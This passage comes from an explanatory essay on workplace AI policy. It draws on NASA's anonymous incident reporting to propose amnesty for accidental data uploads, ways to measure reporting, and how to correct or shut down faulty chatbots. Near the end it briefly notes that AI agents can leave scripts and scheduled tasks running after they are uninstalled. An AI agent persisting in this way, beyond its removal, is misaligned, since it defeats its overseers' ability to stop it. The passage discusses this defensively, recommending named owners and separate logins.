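The FAA can still record the violation. NASA has received more than two million reports and sends alerts about hazards that appear in them.

Some of this would apply easily to AI use at work. An employee who accidentally uploads a Strictly Confidential file has the same reason to stay quiet as a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude. The firm's clause copies the basic bargain by promising no formal warning to anyone who reports an accidental breach within a day.

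Other parts of the scheme transfer badly to AI use. Pilots usually know when they have left their assigned altitude, but an employee may never notice that a chatbot got a price wrong, and so can't report it. The scheme also protects people mainly from official penalties, while many AI users are more afraid that colleagues will think them lazy. Removing names would help with that in a large organisation, but in a team of five, everyone would know from the details who had written the report.

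Nobody within a firm is as independent as NASA, because the people in IT who receive a report also enforce the rules. A professional association could collect reports from many firms and remove the names, which would also let one firm learn from another's mistake, something TWA didn't do. But the association couldn't repair the damage, because a firm can't warn a client whose prices have leaked without knowing which client it was. EU data protection law also generally gives an organisation only 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. The firm therefore needs direct reports with names as well as any anonymous scheme.

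The condition that a breach must be inadvertent depends most on the wording of a policy. Under "use AI responsibly", a manager who wants to punish an employee can argue that the employee should have known better, so a promise to protect honest mistakes gives little protection. Under a clear rule, an employee can show that she misread a label or clicked the wrong file. A clear rule also excludes deliberate use of private accounts from the protection. An employer could offer an amnesty in which staff report the tools they have been using and are not disciplined for past use. That might be the fastest way to complete the list of systems, although nobody seems to have tested it.

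If the firm receives 4 reports in the year before the promise and 20 in the year after, staff may be making more mistakes or hiding fewer of them. The firm can find out which by comparing the reports with its logs. If staff reported 4 of the 40 bad uploads in the logs before the promise and 20 of 40 after it, the promise is working.

People will stop sending reports if nothing happens as a result. This may have happened at the company where employees told Kirlappos and colleagues that nobody acted on security problems. NASA's alerts show pilots that somebody has read their reports. Priya could do the same by posting what the firm changed after each report.

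### Correcting or stopping a system

Suppose an update to a popular chatbot makes it misread discounts in price tables, and staff at the invented organisation have since used it to summarise 200 contracts, some through the approved version and others through private accounts. If the summaries are split in the same proportions as the users were after the director's warning, managers could use the logs to find 95 of them. The other 105 would stay in use with the wrong prices.

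Labelling each AI-written summary would help managers find the rest. People who hide their accounts are the least likely to add the label, but they might come forward if the organisation described the fault to everyone and promised not to discipline anyone who asked for a summary to be checked.

The organisation can switch off its approved chatbot within minutes, but it cannot switch off private accounts. If it offers no replacement, the shutdown might have the same effect as the director's warning, with some people giving up AI and others moving to private accounts. A policy can prepare for this by naming a second approved tool.

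The NCSC warned that consumer AI services may store what people type or use it to improve the service. A clear rule can prevent future uploads, but a firm can't recall a contract that someone has already pasted into a private account.

Agents need extra preparation because they can have their own access rights. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the organisations it studied were securing the identities that machines and agents use to log in. An agent can also leave scripts and scheduled tasks on a computer, and these may keep running after it is uninstalled. If a policy requires every agent to have a named owner and its own login, managers can cut off the agent's access without also locking out an employee whose login it uses.
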